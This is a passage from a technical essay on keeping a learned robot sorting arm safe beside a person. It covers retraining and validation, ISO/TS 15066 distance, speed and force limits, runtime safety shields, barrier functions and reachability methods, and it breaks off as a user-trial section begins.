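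Retraining can change every parameter of a network, whereas an engineer repairing ordinary software can sometimes show that the repair changes only one module. A developer who adds recordings of gloved hands to the training data may improve the arm's response to gloves and unknowingly weaken its response to sleeves. Gao and colleagues therefore treat retrained parameters as candidates that require validation before release.

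Frequent updates limit how much safety a fleet can demonstrate. A thousand robots running continuously accumulate about 730,000 hours in a month. If the developer replaces the network every month, the lowest 95% upper bound the fleet can establish for any one version is about four dangerous failures per million hours, even if none has occurred. Lowering that bound to one per million hours before the next update would take about 4,100 robots, and people would be exposed to them before that level of safety had been shown.

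If the new network differs little from the old one, the old network's record is a reason for some optimism. Engineers in other fields also build trust through small changes to proven designs. But this argument is only as strong as the evidence that the change had little effect on behaviour. Rerunning every earlier test on both versions helps, especially tests of situations in which an earlier version failed.

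The University of York's *Verification of the learned model* requires test data that don't overlap with the training data. If a developer trains the network on failures from a test, passing that test again shows that the network has learned those cases, but gives much weaker evidence about similar ones.

Repeated attempts can also make a bad controller look good. A controller with a true failure rate of 6% has only a 4.5% chance of completing 50 rollouts without a failure. But suppose a developer keeps retraining and retesting until one version has a clean record. If ten successive versions are all this bad, there is a 37% chance that at least one passes. The report on that version would show 50 successes out of 50 and a bound of 5.8% on the failure rate. Readers can only interpret that bound if the developer also reports the versions that failed.

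## What limits on distance, speed and force keep a nearby person from harm?

Testing can estimate how often the sorting arm touches somebody. To set a motion envelope, engineers must also decide how close the arm may come to a person, how fast it may move at that distance and how hard it may hit. They usually take these limits from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016.

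Two kinds of limit matter for a robot that moves by itself. Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot stays far enough away, or slow enough, to stop before a person can touch it. Under power and force limiting, it may touch people, but the force, pressure or energy of the contact must stay below set limits. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, express both as one rule, which requires that at every moment either the robot and the person can't touch or the robot's kinetic energy is below a safe threshold, set to zero for speed and separation monitoring.

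ISO (2025) has now incorporated most of the requirements of TS 15066, including these limits, into a full standard, the second edition of ISO 10218-2, which covers industrial robot applications. The separation distance is in a normative annex, which sets requirements, and the contact limits are in an informative annex, which offers guidance. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) report in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that the contact limits are unchanged. ISO (2016) still lists TS 15066 as current but due for revision.

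The new edition avoids the term "collaborative robot", because only a whole application, including the gripper and the workpieces, can be collaborative. An arm with soft, rounded links can still be dangerous if it holds a knife. The standard applies to workplaces with adult operators and excludes household products, so it covers the sorting table in a workshop but not in a home kitchen.

### Keeping enough distance to stop

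Suppose the person and the robot move straight towards each other. In simplified form, the protective distance is

$$S = v_h(t_r + t_b) + v_r t_r + d_b + C + Z$$

The person moves at speed $v_h$ during the robot's reaction time $t_r$ and its braking time $t_b$. The robot continues at speed $v_r$ until it reacts, then travels a distance $d_b$ while braking. The intrusion allowance $C$ covers how far a hand can get into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. $Z$ covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

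For the sorting table, we assume a person moving at 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, and a total of 30 cm for the two allowances. The arm can stop from 1 m/s in 0.3 seconds, and it decelerates at the same rate from lower speeds.

| Part of the distance | Arm at 1 m/s | Arm at 0.25 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person's travel | 64 cm | 28 cm |
| Arm's travel before it reacts | 10 cm | 2.5 cm |
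| Arm's braking distance | 15 cm | 0.9 cm |
| Allowances | 30 cm | 30 cm |
| Total | 119 cm | 61.4 cm |

Slowing the arm reduces the required separation by 58 cm. Of that, 36 cm comes from the person's travel, because the slower arm stops in 0.075 seconds and she moves less far before it does. Even at a crawl, the arm needs 16 cm of separation for her travel while it reacts, plus the 30 cm of allowances. It must therefore be stationary whenever a hand is within 46 cm, which will happen often at a table where she and the arm reach for the same blocks.

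At full speed, each additional tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 cm to the required distance. If the arm could react only at the end of a half-second action chunk, that distance could grow to 2.49 m. This is one reason to give the stop its own fast path from sensor to brakes (see "How can a learned controller be held inside those limits?").

In *Online verification of multiple safety criteria for a robot trajectory*, Beckert, Pereira and Althoff take the assumed human speed of 1.6 m/s from ISO 13855, a standard for positioning safeguards, and note that people's most extreme movements can be faster. Someone who grabs at a falling block at 2.5 m/s covers 1 m in 0.4 seconds, 36 cm more than the calculation allows for and more than both allowances combined. Their planner therefore checks two conditions. If the person moves no faster than 1.6 m/s, the robot must stop before she can touch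 it. If she moves in any other way included in their broader model of human motion, the robot must be below a preset speed on contact.

### How fast may the arm be moving when it hits a hand?

TS 15066 models a collision as two masses with a spring between them. One mass is the robot's effective mass $m_R$, the part of its inertia that acts at the point of contact. The other is the body part's effective mass $m_H$. The spring is the tissue, with stiffness $k$. Zanella and colleagues derive the speed limit step by step.

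The robot arrives at speed $v$ and the hand is at rest. The tissue compresses until both move at the same speed, which conservation of momentum fixes at $m_R v/(m_R+m_H)$. By then, the two masses together have lost kinetic energy of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu v^2, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R m_H}{m_R + m_H}$$

and the spring has stored it. A spring compressed with force $F$ stores $F^2/2k$. If $F_{\max}$ is the highest force the body part may receive, the highest permissible speed is

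$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

TS 15066 assumes that the two bodies don't rebound. Zanella and colleagues point out that this assumption doesn't affect the limit, because the force peaks before any rebound begins.

Values commonly used for a hand are a mass of 0.6 kg, a stiffness of 75 N/mm and a limit of 280 N for a brief contact. If the robot's effective mass is 3 kg, then $\mu$ is 0.5 kg and

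$$v_{\max} = \frac{280}{\sqrt{0.5 \times 75{,}000}} \approx 1.45\ \text{m/s}$$

At its top speed of 1 m/s, the sorting arm would hit a hand with a force of about 194 N. Under this model, the arm never has to slow down for a hand that is free to move.

The robot has to be within the limit before it touches anyone, because it can't react in time afterwards. In this example the force peaks about 4 milliseconds after first contact, and robots that detect collisions take around 100 milliseconds to react.

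The result also assumes that the hand is still. The force depends on the relative speed, so if she reaches towards the arm at 1.6 m/s while it moves at 1 m/s, the force is about 500 N. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) assumes, as most such methods do, that people don't actively move into a harmful contact. That is surprisingly generous, given that the separation distance is calculated for the same person rushing at the robot. The assumption is partly defensible, since a hand moving at 1.6 m/s would exceed the limit even against a stationary arm of this mass, but people do reach quickly for things without looking.

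The robot's effective mass is also uncertain. TS 15066 estimates it as half the total moving mass plus the payload. Experiments cited by Zanella and colleagues found that this estimate is often too cautious, though it can be too low in some arm positions. For a free hand, the error has little effect on the speed limit, because the hand is light and gets pushed away. Raising the effective mass from 3 to 10 kg lowers the limit only from 1.45 to 1.36 m/s. However, the model covers the impact only up to the moment of greatest compression. If an arm with an effective mass of 3 kg hits the hand at 1 m/s, the hand is moving at 0.83 m/s by that moment and may then hit the edge of the bin.

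### Why clamping and sharp tools tighten the limit

*3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) considers an arm that moves down towards a table and may trap a hand against it. A trapped hand can't move away, so all of the robot's energy goes into compressing it. In the formula, $m_H$ becomes infinite, so $\mu$ equals the robot's whole effective mass. The speed limit for the 3 kg arm falls from 1.45 to 0.59 m/s.

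Zanella and colleagues recommend that engineers also use the lower force limit for sustained contact here. For the hand, that limit is 140 N, half the brief-contact limit, which gives a speed limit of 0.30 m/s. The robot's mass now matters much more, and with an effective mass of 10 kg the speed limit is 0.16 m/s. Even a slow arm can keep squeezing after the first impact, so it also has to detect the contact and stop pushing.

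Sharp tools concentrate force on a small area. When pressure limits the contact, the permissible force is the permissible pressure times the contact area, and the permissible speed is proportional to that force. A gripper edge with a tenth of the contact area must therefore move at no more than a tenth of the speed.

Thumm and colleagues set limits on the robot's kinetic energy for several body parts and tool shapes. The table shows their limits for the hand and the corresponding speeds for a robot with an effective mass of 3 kg.

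| Shape that hits the hand | Hand clamped | Hand free |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blunt | 0.49 J (0.57 m/s) | 0.49 J (0.57 m/s) |
| Sheet | 0.11 J (0.27 m/s) | 0.9 J (0.77 m/s) |
| Wedge | 0.05 J (0.18 m/s) | 2.0 J (1.15 m/s) |
| Edge | 0.02 J (0.12 m/s) | 0.375 J (0.50 m/s) |

Thumm and colleagues limit a blunt blow to a free hand to 0.57 m/s, although the two-body model allowed 1.45 m/s. The two limits use similar energies, 0.49 J for Thumm and colleagues and 0.52 J for the two-body model, which is the energy stored in the tissue by 280 N at 75 N/mm. But Thumm and colleagues apply their figure to the robot's entire kinetic energy, and in the two-body model only a sixth of that energy goes into compressing the hand. Zanella and colleagues criticise limits of this kind as needlessly strict when the person can recoil. The stricter limit does, however, leave room for a hand that moves towards the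 arm at up to about 0.9 m/s.

A wedge is allowed to hit a free hand with four times the energy of a blunt surface because the limits for blunt surfaces come from ISO values based on when people begin to feel pain, while those for sharp shapes come from experiments on skin damage. An impact within the wedge limit could therefore still hurt a good deal.

Running the robot at no more than 0.25 m/s near people, a popular simple rule, does not always keep it within the limits for clamped contact. Beckert and colleagues quote the rule's original justification, that a slow robot gives people time to withdraw or stop it, so the rule was never a limit on injury. At 0.25 m/s the 3 kg arm has 0.094 J of kinetic energy, nearly five times the limit for an edge on a clamped hand. With a blunt surface, a robot moving at that speed would need an effective mass of about 16 kg to exceed the limit. Thumm and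 colleagues therefore reject the rule for heavy robots and for sharp tools.

The face is more delicate than the hand. The limit for blunt contact with the face is 0.11 J, or 0.27 m/s at 3 kg, and the person opposite brings her face within the robot's reach whenever she leans over to look into the bin. Thumm and colleagues' table has no separate limit for the eye.

### Where the pain and injury limits come from

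The pain limits in TS 15066 rest mainly on a study at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when it began to hurt. For contacts shorter than half a second, TS 15066 multiplies the limits by at least two, because tissue tolerates brief loads better. The 280 N limit for a hand is therefore an extrapolation from slow presses, though Zanella and colleagues say it is consistent with other experimental evidence.

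A hundred people is a reasonable sample for estimating an average but a small one for finding the most sensitive people. Even if a pressure had hurt none of them, it could still hurt up to 3% of similar adults under the zero-failure bound from the previous section. Results from healthy adults are also a poor guide to how much pressure would hurt a child or an old person with thin skin.

Researchers can't injure volunteers to measure injury limits. *A Survey of Methods for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (Lasota, Fong and Shah, 2017) describes collisions between robots and crash-test dummies, impacts on abdominal tissue from pigs, and some experiments with people. Energy limits for fractures come largely from tests on dead bodies and dummies and from reconstructed accidents. So researchers know roughly how much energy breaks a skull, but much less about how much bruises or cuts a living person,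 and bruises and cuts are the more likely injuries at a sorting table.

Zanella and colleagues argue that pain limits are a cautious substitute, because pressure begins to hurt before it injures. That is plausible for blunt contact, but Thumm and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which the ISO limits were too high to prevent skin damage when a sharp edge pressed on a clamped body part. Their own limits for sharp tools also have a weakness, because they depend on human skin behaving like an animal's dew claws. *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects* (2024) is also, according to its title, a "surrogate study" for a database of human hand injuries.

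The evidence is improving. Newer experiments measure brief impacts directly, distinguish the point where pain begins from the most pain people can tolerate, and report how much people vary. TS 15066 states that its limits come from limited data and may change. For now, the hand limit is a sensible working value with an unknown margin.

### What fixed zones cost

The simplest way to keep a distance is a fixed zone that stops the robot when anybody enters it. With such a zone at the sorting table, the arm would never move, because the person opposite always sits within 1.19 m of it. A speed limit that depends on her distance from the arm can let it move while she is there. If her nearest hand is 80 cm away, the separation formula allows the arm about 0.5 m/s.

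To compare safety rules, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five jobs at a robot's table, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, for three minutes each. They then simulated how much of its programmed motion the robot would have completed under each rule.

| Safety rule | Motion completed |
| --- | --- |
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
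| Stop at the last moment that still prevents contact | 59.2% |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% |
| Allow contact, with limits for a clamped person throughout | 82.3% |
| Allow contact, with clamped limits only where clamping is possible | 92.6% |

Tracking the person's position recovers more than half of the lost motion without permitting any contact with a moving robot. Allowing low-energy contact recovers most of the rest, but it makes the safety rule depend on the pain and injury data, which a rule that prevents contact doesn't need.

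The robot was switched off while the people were recorded, so they couldn't react to it, but this seems to have made little difference. When Thumm and colleagues ran two of the rules on a real arm with a person working beside it, the arm completed 93.7% of its motion with contact allowed and 55.9% with contact prevented.

In *Improving Efficiency of Human-Robot Coexistence while Guaranteeing Safety*, Pereira, Baumann and colleagues had people work beside a robot on three separate days. With limits that followed the person, the robot spent 36% less time stopped than with fixed zones. Participants felt safer as the days went on under both systems. In Thumm and colleagues' simulation, the equivalent change cut the lost motion by 56%. The gain evidently depends on the job and how often people come close.

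Both groups tracked people with motion-capture equipment, which few workshops have. According to Zanella and colleagues, most industrial installations don't adapt their limits to the person, partly because the sensing isn't reliable enough and partly because small firms prefer something cheaper and simpler. Their caution is reasonable, because a camera system that fails to recognise a gloved hand would leave the arm running at full speed. A light curtain, which stops the robot when anything interrupts its beams, works equally well whether or not the hand is gloved.

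## How can a learned controller be held inside those limits?

A light curtain stops the sorting arm without any information about the network that controls it. More flexible safety filters, which check each command and replace it if necessary, are equally independent of the network.

### A complicated controller with a simple backup

Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting programs. Suppose a programmer has a slow program that she has proved correct and a fast one that is too complicated to verify. She can still use the fast one safely if a small verified component lets it rearrange the items in a list, but not add, delete or change any, and then checks in one pass whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program misses its deadline, the slow program does the sorting. The output is always correct,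 and a faulty fast program can only delay it.

A robot's command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right command. Sha's answer is to check where the command leads. If a simple, trusted controller could still keep the machine stable from the resulting state, the command can go through, even if it is a poor one. Engineers call this the Simplex architecture. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule, here in slightly simplified notation:

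$$u_{\text{act}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{des}} & \text{if } \phi(x, u_{\text{des}}) \in \mathcal{C}_S \\ u_b & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $u_{\text{des}}$ is the network's command, $u_b$ is the backup's command, and $\phi(x, u_{\text{des}})$ is the state the machine would reach from state $x$ one time step later. $\mathcal{C}_S$ is the set of safe states.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses the 747's control laws, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

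*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which the untrusted controller was a person. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet went into a dive. An automatic system detected the coming crash, levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system didn't have to diagnose why the pilot was steering badly. Hobbs and colleagues call such mechanisms runtime assurance and expect the same approach to work for neural networks.

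### What engineers have to prove instead

A filter has to act before the robot breaches a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car moving at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no command can prevent a crash. The sorting arm needs 15 cm to brake from 1 m/s, so if it is moving toward a motionless hand at that speed and is 10 cm away, it can't stop in time. The filter must therefore keep the arm in a smaller set of states, from which it can always stay within its limits.

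If the filter can do this for every possible command, engineers can prove safety without analysing the network at all. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verification then gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when the controller changes. For the limits that the filter enforces, this largely solves the problem of losing test evidence after every retraining. The evidence for the filter remains valid unless the new network changes something the proof relies on, such as the arm's braking time, which may increase if the arm starts lifting heavier objects.

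The developer now has to show that the sensors locate people within a known error, that nobody moves faster than the filter assumes, that the arm brakes in the stated time, and that the filter's code is correct. Sha adds that faults in the complex software must not corrupt the simple part or delay it, which is a good reason to run the sorting arm's filter on its own processor.

Most of these claims are much easier to test than "the network never strikes a hand". A technician can measure the braking distance in an afternoon. The claim about locating hands is the exception, because the filter may need a learned detector, which would bring back part of the original problem (see "What harm can still happen inside the limits?").

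Hobbs and colleagues also warn that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it. Some arithmetic supports them. Suppose the network outputs a dangerous command once an hour. To keep dangerous contacts to one in a million hours, the filter may miss only one such command in a million, and showing this takes about 3 million tests without a miss. If the network does so only once every 100 hours, the filter may miss one in 10,000, and about 30,000 tests are enough. Both estimates are too optimistic if the network and the filter tend to fail together.

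The filter's proof also covers only what the filter checks. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing work concentrates on matters such as collisions and road boundaries rather than on whether the vehicle can still complete its mission.

### Can anyone verify the network itself?

A filter would be unnecessary if engineers could prove that the network never outputs a dangerous command. Tools for this exist. They take a network $\mathcal{N}$, a condition $\mathcal{P}$ on its inputs and a description $\mathcal{Q}$ of forbidden outputs, and search for a counterexample:

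$$\exists x:\ \mathcal{P}(x) \wedge \mathcal{Q}(\mathcal{N}(x))$$

For example, $\mathcal{P}$ could be "the laser sensor measures less than 20 cm ahead" and $\mathcal{Q}$ could be "drive forward". If the tool proves that no such $x$ exists, the rule holds for every input in the region, including those nobody tested.

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) explains why this doesn't work for a VLA. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it efficiently in general, and existing tools handle only small networks. Cameras add another difficulty, because somebody would have to write a $\mathcal{P}$ that describes every image with a hand in it.

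Corsi and colleagues therefore split the controller in two. A large model processes the camera images and the instruction and summarises them as a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A tiny network combines this list with readings from simple safety sensors, such as distances measured by laser, and selects the action. With two layers of 32 units and a couple of dozen inputs, the tiny network has roughly 2,000 parameters. The researchers verify only this network, but they do so for every list the large model could output, so the result holds even if the large model completely misinterprets the scene.

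Training rarely makes the tiny network safe everywhere, so the verifier identifies the regions where it is safe. Elsewhere, a run-time shield checks each action and replaces it if it is unsafe. Corsi and colleagues tested this in simulation on a simple two-dimensional task, an indoor wheeled robot and an outdoor four-legged robot, and reported no safety violations. The indoor controller also ran on a real robot without retraining.

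Their guarantee is probabilistic. With a stated confidence, at most a share $\rho$ of the certified region is unsafe. But a robot doesn't visit every part equally often. If $\rho$ is 0.1% and the robot spreads its time evenly over the whole input space, at most 0.1% of its decisions are violations. If it spends all its time in 1% of that space, the bound rises to 10%. A sorting arm that repeats similar motions all day is closer to the second case.

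The experiments also involved moving around obstacles with a fixed set of actions, which is very different from controlling six joints beside a person's hands. Still, the work gives developers an estimate, before deployment, of how often the filter might have to intervene, which a filter alone doesn't provide.

### A shield that always has a way to stop

*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) describes a filter, called a safety shield, for a robot arm that learns by trial and error. The learned controller sets a new target position every 0.2 seconds, while the shield checks the motion every 4 milliseconds, or about 50 times per decision. The same arrangement would let an arm with half-second action chunks react mid-chunk to a person's hand.

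In each cycle, the shield does the following:

1. It takes the next short piece of the proposed movement and appends a braking motion, which brings the arm to a stop along the same path.
2. It computes all the space that the arm could occupy during both parts.
3. It computes every place that the person could reach before the arm has stopped. To do so, it encloses each body part in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, and enlarges the capsule by the person's top speed multiplied by the time.
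4. If the two regions don't overlap, the arm executes the piece of movement, and the shield stores the braking motion. If they do overlap, the arm runs the braking motion stored in the previous cycle.

The regions in steps 2 and 3 are reachable sets, deliberately made too large because a region that is too small would make the check worthless. Capsules make the computation fast because checking whether two of them overlap is simple geometry. A check took 0.5 milliseconds on average on a laptop.

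Suppose the sorting arm's cycle lasts 0.1 seconds, which is far too long in practice but makes the numbers easier to follow. The other assumptions are the same as for the separation distance earlier. A plan to continue at full speed for one cycle and then brake takes 0.4 seconds, and it passes if the person's hand is at least 119 cm away.

| Cycle | Distance to her hand | Proposed movement | Distance required | What the arm does |
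| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 140 cm | Continue at 1 m/s | 119 cm | Continues |
| 2 | 114 cm | Continue at 1 m/s | 119 cm | Runs the braking motion stored in cycle 1 |
| 3 | 106 cm | Continue at 0.67 m/s | 91 cm | Continues at 0.67 m/s |

During cycle 1, she reaches towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, and the distance shrinks by 26 cm. The next plan fails, so the arm brakes during cycle 2 and slows to 0.67 m/s. Meanwhile, she has stopped reaching. The slower arm needs less room, so it can continue at 0.67 m/s. A plan to accelerate back to 1 m/s would have needed 117 cm and failed. If she had kept reaching, the distance in cycle 3 would have been 90 cm, and the arm would have braked to a standstill with her hand still 51 cm away.

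### Why the shield never runs out of options

Thumm and Althoff prove by induction over the cycles that at the start of every cycle the arm has a verified braking motion, meaning one in which it can't touch anybody while it is still moving.

At the start, the arm is stationary, and its braking motion is to stay where it is. Now suppose the claim is true at the start of some cycle. If the new plan passes, the arm executes a movement that can't touch anybody, and the braking motion at the end of that plan is ready for the next cycle. If the new plan fails, the arm follows the stored braking motion, and the rest of that motion is still available in the next cycle. Either way, the claim is true at the start of the next cycle, and therefore at the start of every later one, whatever the network outputs.

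A braking motion verified one cycle ago remains safe whatever the person has done since, because the shield checked it against everywhere she could move. If the shield checked only her most likely movement, the arm could work closer to her, but one unexpected grab would invalidate the proof.

The shield gives no guarantee if someone switches it on while the arm is swinging past a person, because there is no stored braking motion yet. In the proof, a stationary arm also counts as safe, even if somebody walks into it.

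Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation, using a motion-capture recording of a person who walks up to a table and works with a wrench. Without the shield, the arm had a dangerous collision in about 20% of episodes when its goals were random. When the person stood in the arm's direct path, the rate was still about 25% in the second half of training. With the shield, there were no dangerous collisions in either experiment. Every episode replayed the same recording with small shifts in position and timing, so this is mainly evidence that the program does what the proof assumes. The simulated arm also followed its planned path exactly, which a real arm doesn't. Thumm and colleagues later added a bounded tracking error to the calculation.

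### How well people keep to the assumptions

Thumm and Althoff assume that no part of the body moves faster than 2 m/s. Liu, Roehm and colleagues, in *Provably Safe Motion of Mobile Robots in Human Environments*, tested a similar assumption on real pedestrians. Their filter for mobile robots also brakes unless it can verify a plan, but it takes into account each person's current speed and direction. It assumes that pedestrians walk at no more than 2 m/s and change their velocity by no more than 0.6 m/s each second. The filter therefore doesn't have to allow for someone walking away from the robot to turn round instantly, so the space it predicts they could occupy is much smaller.

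Liu and colleagues compared the predictions with film of 420 pedestrians on a street in Zurich. In 98.80% of 20,084 test cases, the pedestrian stayed inside the predicted region for the next 1.6 seconds. Of the 241 failures, 229 involved people moving faster than 2 m/s and 12 involved people who changed direction too quickly. The test was somewhat lenient, because they had used the same film to choose the acceleration limit.

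A failure rate of 1.2% is far higher than one in a million. For a failure to end in a collision, the pedestrian would also have to be close to the robot and heading for it, so 1.2% is not the collision rate. Liu and colleagues suggest using the model where people can be required to walk rather than run, such as in a production plant, or widening the limits elsewhere. At the sorting table, a hand can easily move faster than walking speed, so the developer would need measurements of hand movements.

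### Allowing gentle contact

The same shield can enforce limits on contact. Thumm and colleagues changed the check so that the two regions may overlap if the arm's energy is below the limit for the body part involved. The limit is often lower for a trapped hand, so the shield must also check whether trapping is possible. It can rule out trapping if the person can't reach any fixed surface in the time considered, if the gap between the arm and the surface is wider than the body part, or if every part of the arm is moving away from the surface. It makes a similar check for trapping between two parts of the arm.

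They tested this on a real arm by letting it hit a force-measuring device that imitates the stiffness of different body parts. They took five measurements for each combination of four contact shapes and five body parts, and none of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit. The tests are good evidence that the shield controls the arm's energy, but they didn't test how well the system tracks people, because the imaginary person's position was entered by hand.

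### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function slows the robot gradually. Let $h$ be the safety margin, for example the distance between arm and hand minus the smallest permissible distance. The filter only permits commands for which

$$\dot{h} \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which the margin changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. Solving the inequality gives

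$$h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$$

so a margin that starts positive never becomes negative. Among the permitted commands, the filter picks the one closest to the network's. For many robots this is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve in every control cycle. Hobbs and colleagues mention these smooth, minimal corrections as one reason for the growing popularity of runtime assurance.

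In one dimension, let the arm approach at speed $v_r$ while the person approaches at speed $v_h$. The margin then changes at a rate of $-(v_r + v_h)$, and the condition becomes

$$v_r \le \alpha h - v_h$$

With $\alpha = 2$ per second and a margin of 0.3 m, $\alpha h$ is 0.6 m/s. If the person is still, the arm may approach at up to 0.6 m/s. If she comes towards it at 1.6 m/s, $v_r$ can be at most −1 m/s, so the arm has to retreat at at least 1 m/s.

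In the second case, the arm is approaching at 0.6 m/s and can't instantly switch to retreating at 1 m/s. At its braking rate of 3.3 m/s², the change takes 0.48 seconds, during which the gap shrinks by 67 cm, more than twice the margin. Even if the arm could reverse at once, she would still be gaining on it, and the required retreat would soon exceed its top speed of 1 m/s. The inequality gives a guarantee only if the robot can always carry out some command that satisfies it, and for a real arm, proving this is usually the hard part. One remedy is to include the stopping distance in $h$ and count a stationary arm as safe, which makes the method resemble the shield.

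The choice of $\alpha$ matters even when the person is still. A higher value lets the arm keep its speed for longer but then requires harder braking. If the arm follows the limit exactly, its speed is $\alpha h$ and it must decelerate at $\alpha$ times its speed. An arm that starts braking from 1 m/s and can decelerate at 3.3 m/s² can therefore use an $\alpha$ of at most 3.3 per second.

Engineers can also apply a barrier to energy. *ContactRL* (2025) places a filter between a learned controller and the robot's driver that keeps the kinetic energy of the gripper below a maximum, with the aim of keeping contact forces under 50 N. In effect, the margin is

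$$h = E_{\max} - \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$$

Unlike the shield, this filter doesn't need people's positions. But converting energy to force requires the stiffness of the contact. For a trapped hand with a stiffness of 75 N/mm, 50 N corresponds to about 0.017 J, or 0.11 m/s for an arm with an effective mass of 3 kg. The arm would have to move this slowly even with nobody in the room.

### Searching for a way around

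Thumm and Althoff's shield considers only one escape, braking along the planned path. A predictive safety filter searches for others, such as swerving around the hand. In each cycle it looks for a sequence of $N$ commands that starts as close as possible to the network's command and ends in a safe state:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_0 - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k),\;\; x_k \in \mathcal{X},\;\; x_N \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{stop}}$$

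The function $f$ models how the robot and the person move, and $w_k$ is a disturbance within known bounds. $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of permitted states, and $\mathcal{X}_{\text{stop}}$ contains states in which the robot can safely remain. The constraints must hold for every disturbance within the bounds. The robot carries out the first command and then repeats the search. If it finds no new plan in time, it follows the rest of the previous one. A similar induction therefore applies.

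To cover the next 0.4 seconds in steps of 10 milliseconds, a six-jointed arm has to choose $40 \times 6 = 240$ numbers in each cycle. This is manageable because the count grows only in proportion to the number of joints and steps. But swerving left and swerving right may be separate solutions with nothing safe in between, and the time needed to find one is hard to predict. Thumm and Althoff similarly object that an earlier safety layer, which replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one, is formally correct only if its solver finds an exact solution in the available time.

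### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability treats safety as a game between the robot and the worst possible person. From each state $x$, the robot chooses its commands $u$ to keep the smallest future margin as large as possible, while the person chooses her movements $d$ to make it as small as possible. The outcome $V(x,t)$ is the worst margin that will occur between time $t$ and a final time $T$ if both play perfectly. It satisfies

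$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \min\Big\{0,\ \max_u \min_d\ \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d)\Big\} = 0, \qquad V(x,T) = h(x)$$

A computer solves this equation backwards in time before the robot operates. States with $V \ge 0$ are safe. During operation, the filter looks up $V$ and lets the network control the robot until the state approaches the boundary of this safe set, where the filter applies the robot's best move. Given the model, the set is the largest any controller could keep safe, so no other method can allow the network more freedom with the same guarantee.

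The designer has to define losing carefully. If any contact counts as losing, an arm with a top speed of 1 m/s can't avoid a hand moving at 1.6 m/s for long, and no state is safe on a small table. If only contact with a moving arm counts, the arm must start to brake from 1 m/s when the hand is 63 cm away, plus allowances. Under the same assumptions, a shield with a 4-millisecond cycle would brake about 1 cm earlier. The full solution is therefore almost no better than the shield in one dimension, though it could gain more where the arm has room to swerve.

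The main obstacle is the size of the calculation. The usual method divides every dimension of the state into a grid. With 100 points per dimension, a state with two dimensions, the gap and the arm's speed, needs 10,000 grid points. The positions and speeds of six joints plus the position of one hand make 15 dimensions and $10^{30}$ points, which no computer can store. Researchers can simplify the model or approximate $V$ with a neural network, but an approximation needs its own proof that it never overestimates how safe a state is.

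### Which method suits an arm beside a person?

| Method | Guarantee, if its assumptions hold | Where it is too cautious | Computing time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verifying a small network | Obeys a rule in most of a certified region, with stated confidence | Other inputs still need a shield | Long, but before use |
| Reachability shield | A moving arm never touches anybody, or only below an energy limit | Assumes the worst movement, and only ever brakes | About 0.5 ms per check |
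| Control barrier function | The margin never becomes negative | Depends on the choice of $h$ and $\alpha$ | Usually short |
| Predictive safety filter | A safe plan is always available | Must leave room for every disturbance | Longer and hard to bound |
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Stays in the largest safe set | Least cautious for a given model | Impractical beforehand for a whole arm, then short |

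For the sorting arm, the reachability shield looks like the most practical choice today. The computation it needs grows only modestly with the number of joints, and its fallback is to stop the arm, which engineers can test on the real machine. Run-time checks also seem fast enough for an arm, although Corsi and colleagues object that checking every action takes a lot of computation. In Thumm and colleagues' comparison, a fixed zone took 0.09 milliseconds per cycle, a shield that prevents contact took 0.15, and the shield that permits gentle contact took 0.41. Their real arm had a control cycle of 6 milliseconds.

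A method can also look efficient because it makes stronger assumptions. One alternative in the same comparison limits the arm's speed according to the arm's effective mass, and it completed 83.4% of the programmed motion with a blunt gripper. But it assumes the person stands still, so it offers no guarantee for someone who moves.

### Trials with people

Römer, Thumm and others have evaluated filters mostly by the robot's behaviour, but Pereira and colleagues also questioned the people working beside it. They recruited 28 adults aged 22 to 30 with little or no experience of robots. They randomly assigned 15 to work with a contact-preventing shield like Thumm and Althoff's and 13 to work with a fixed zone.

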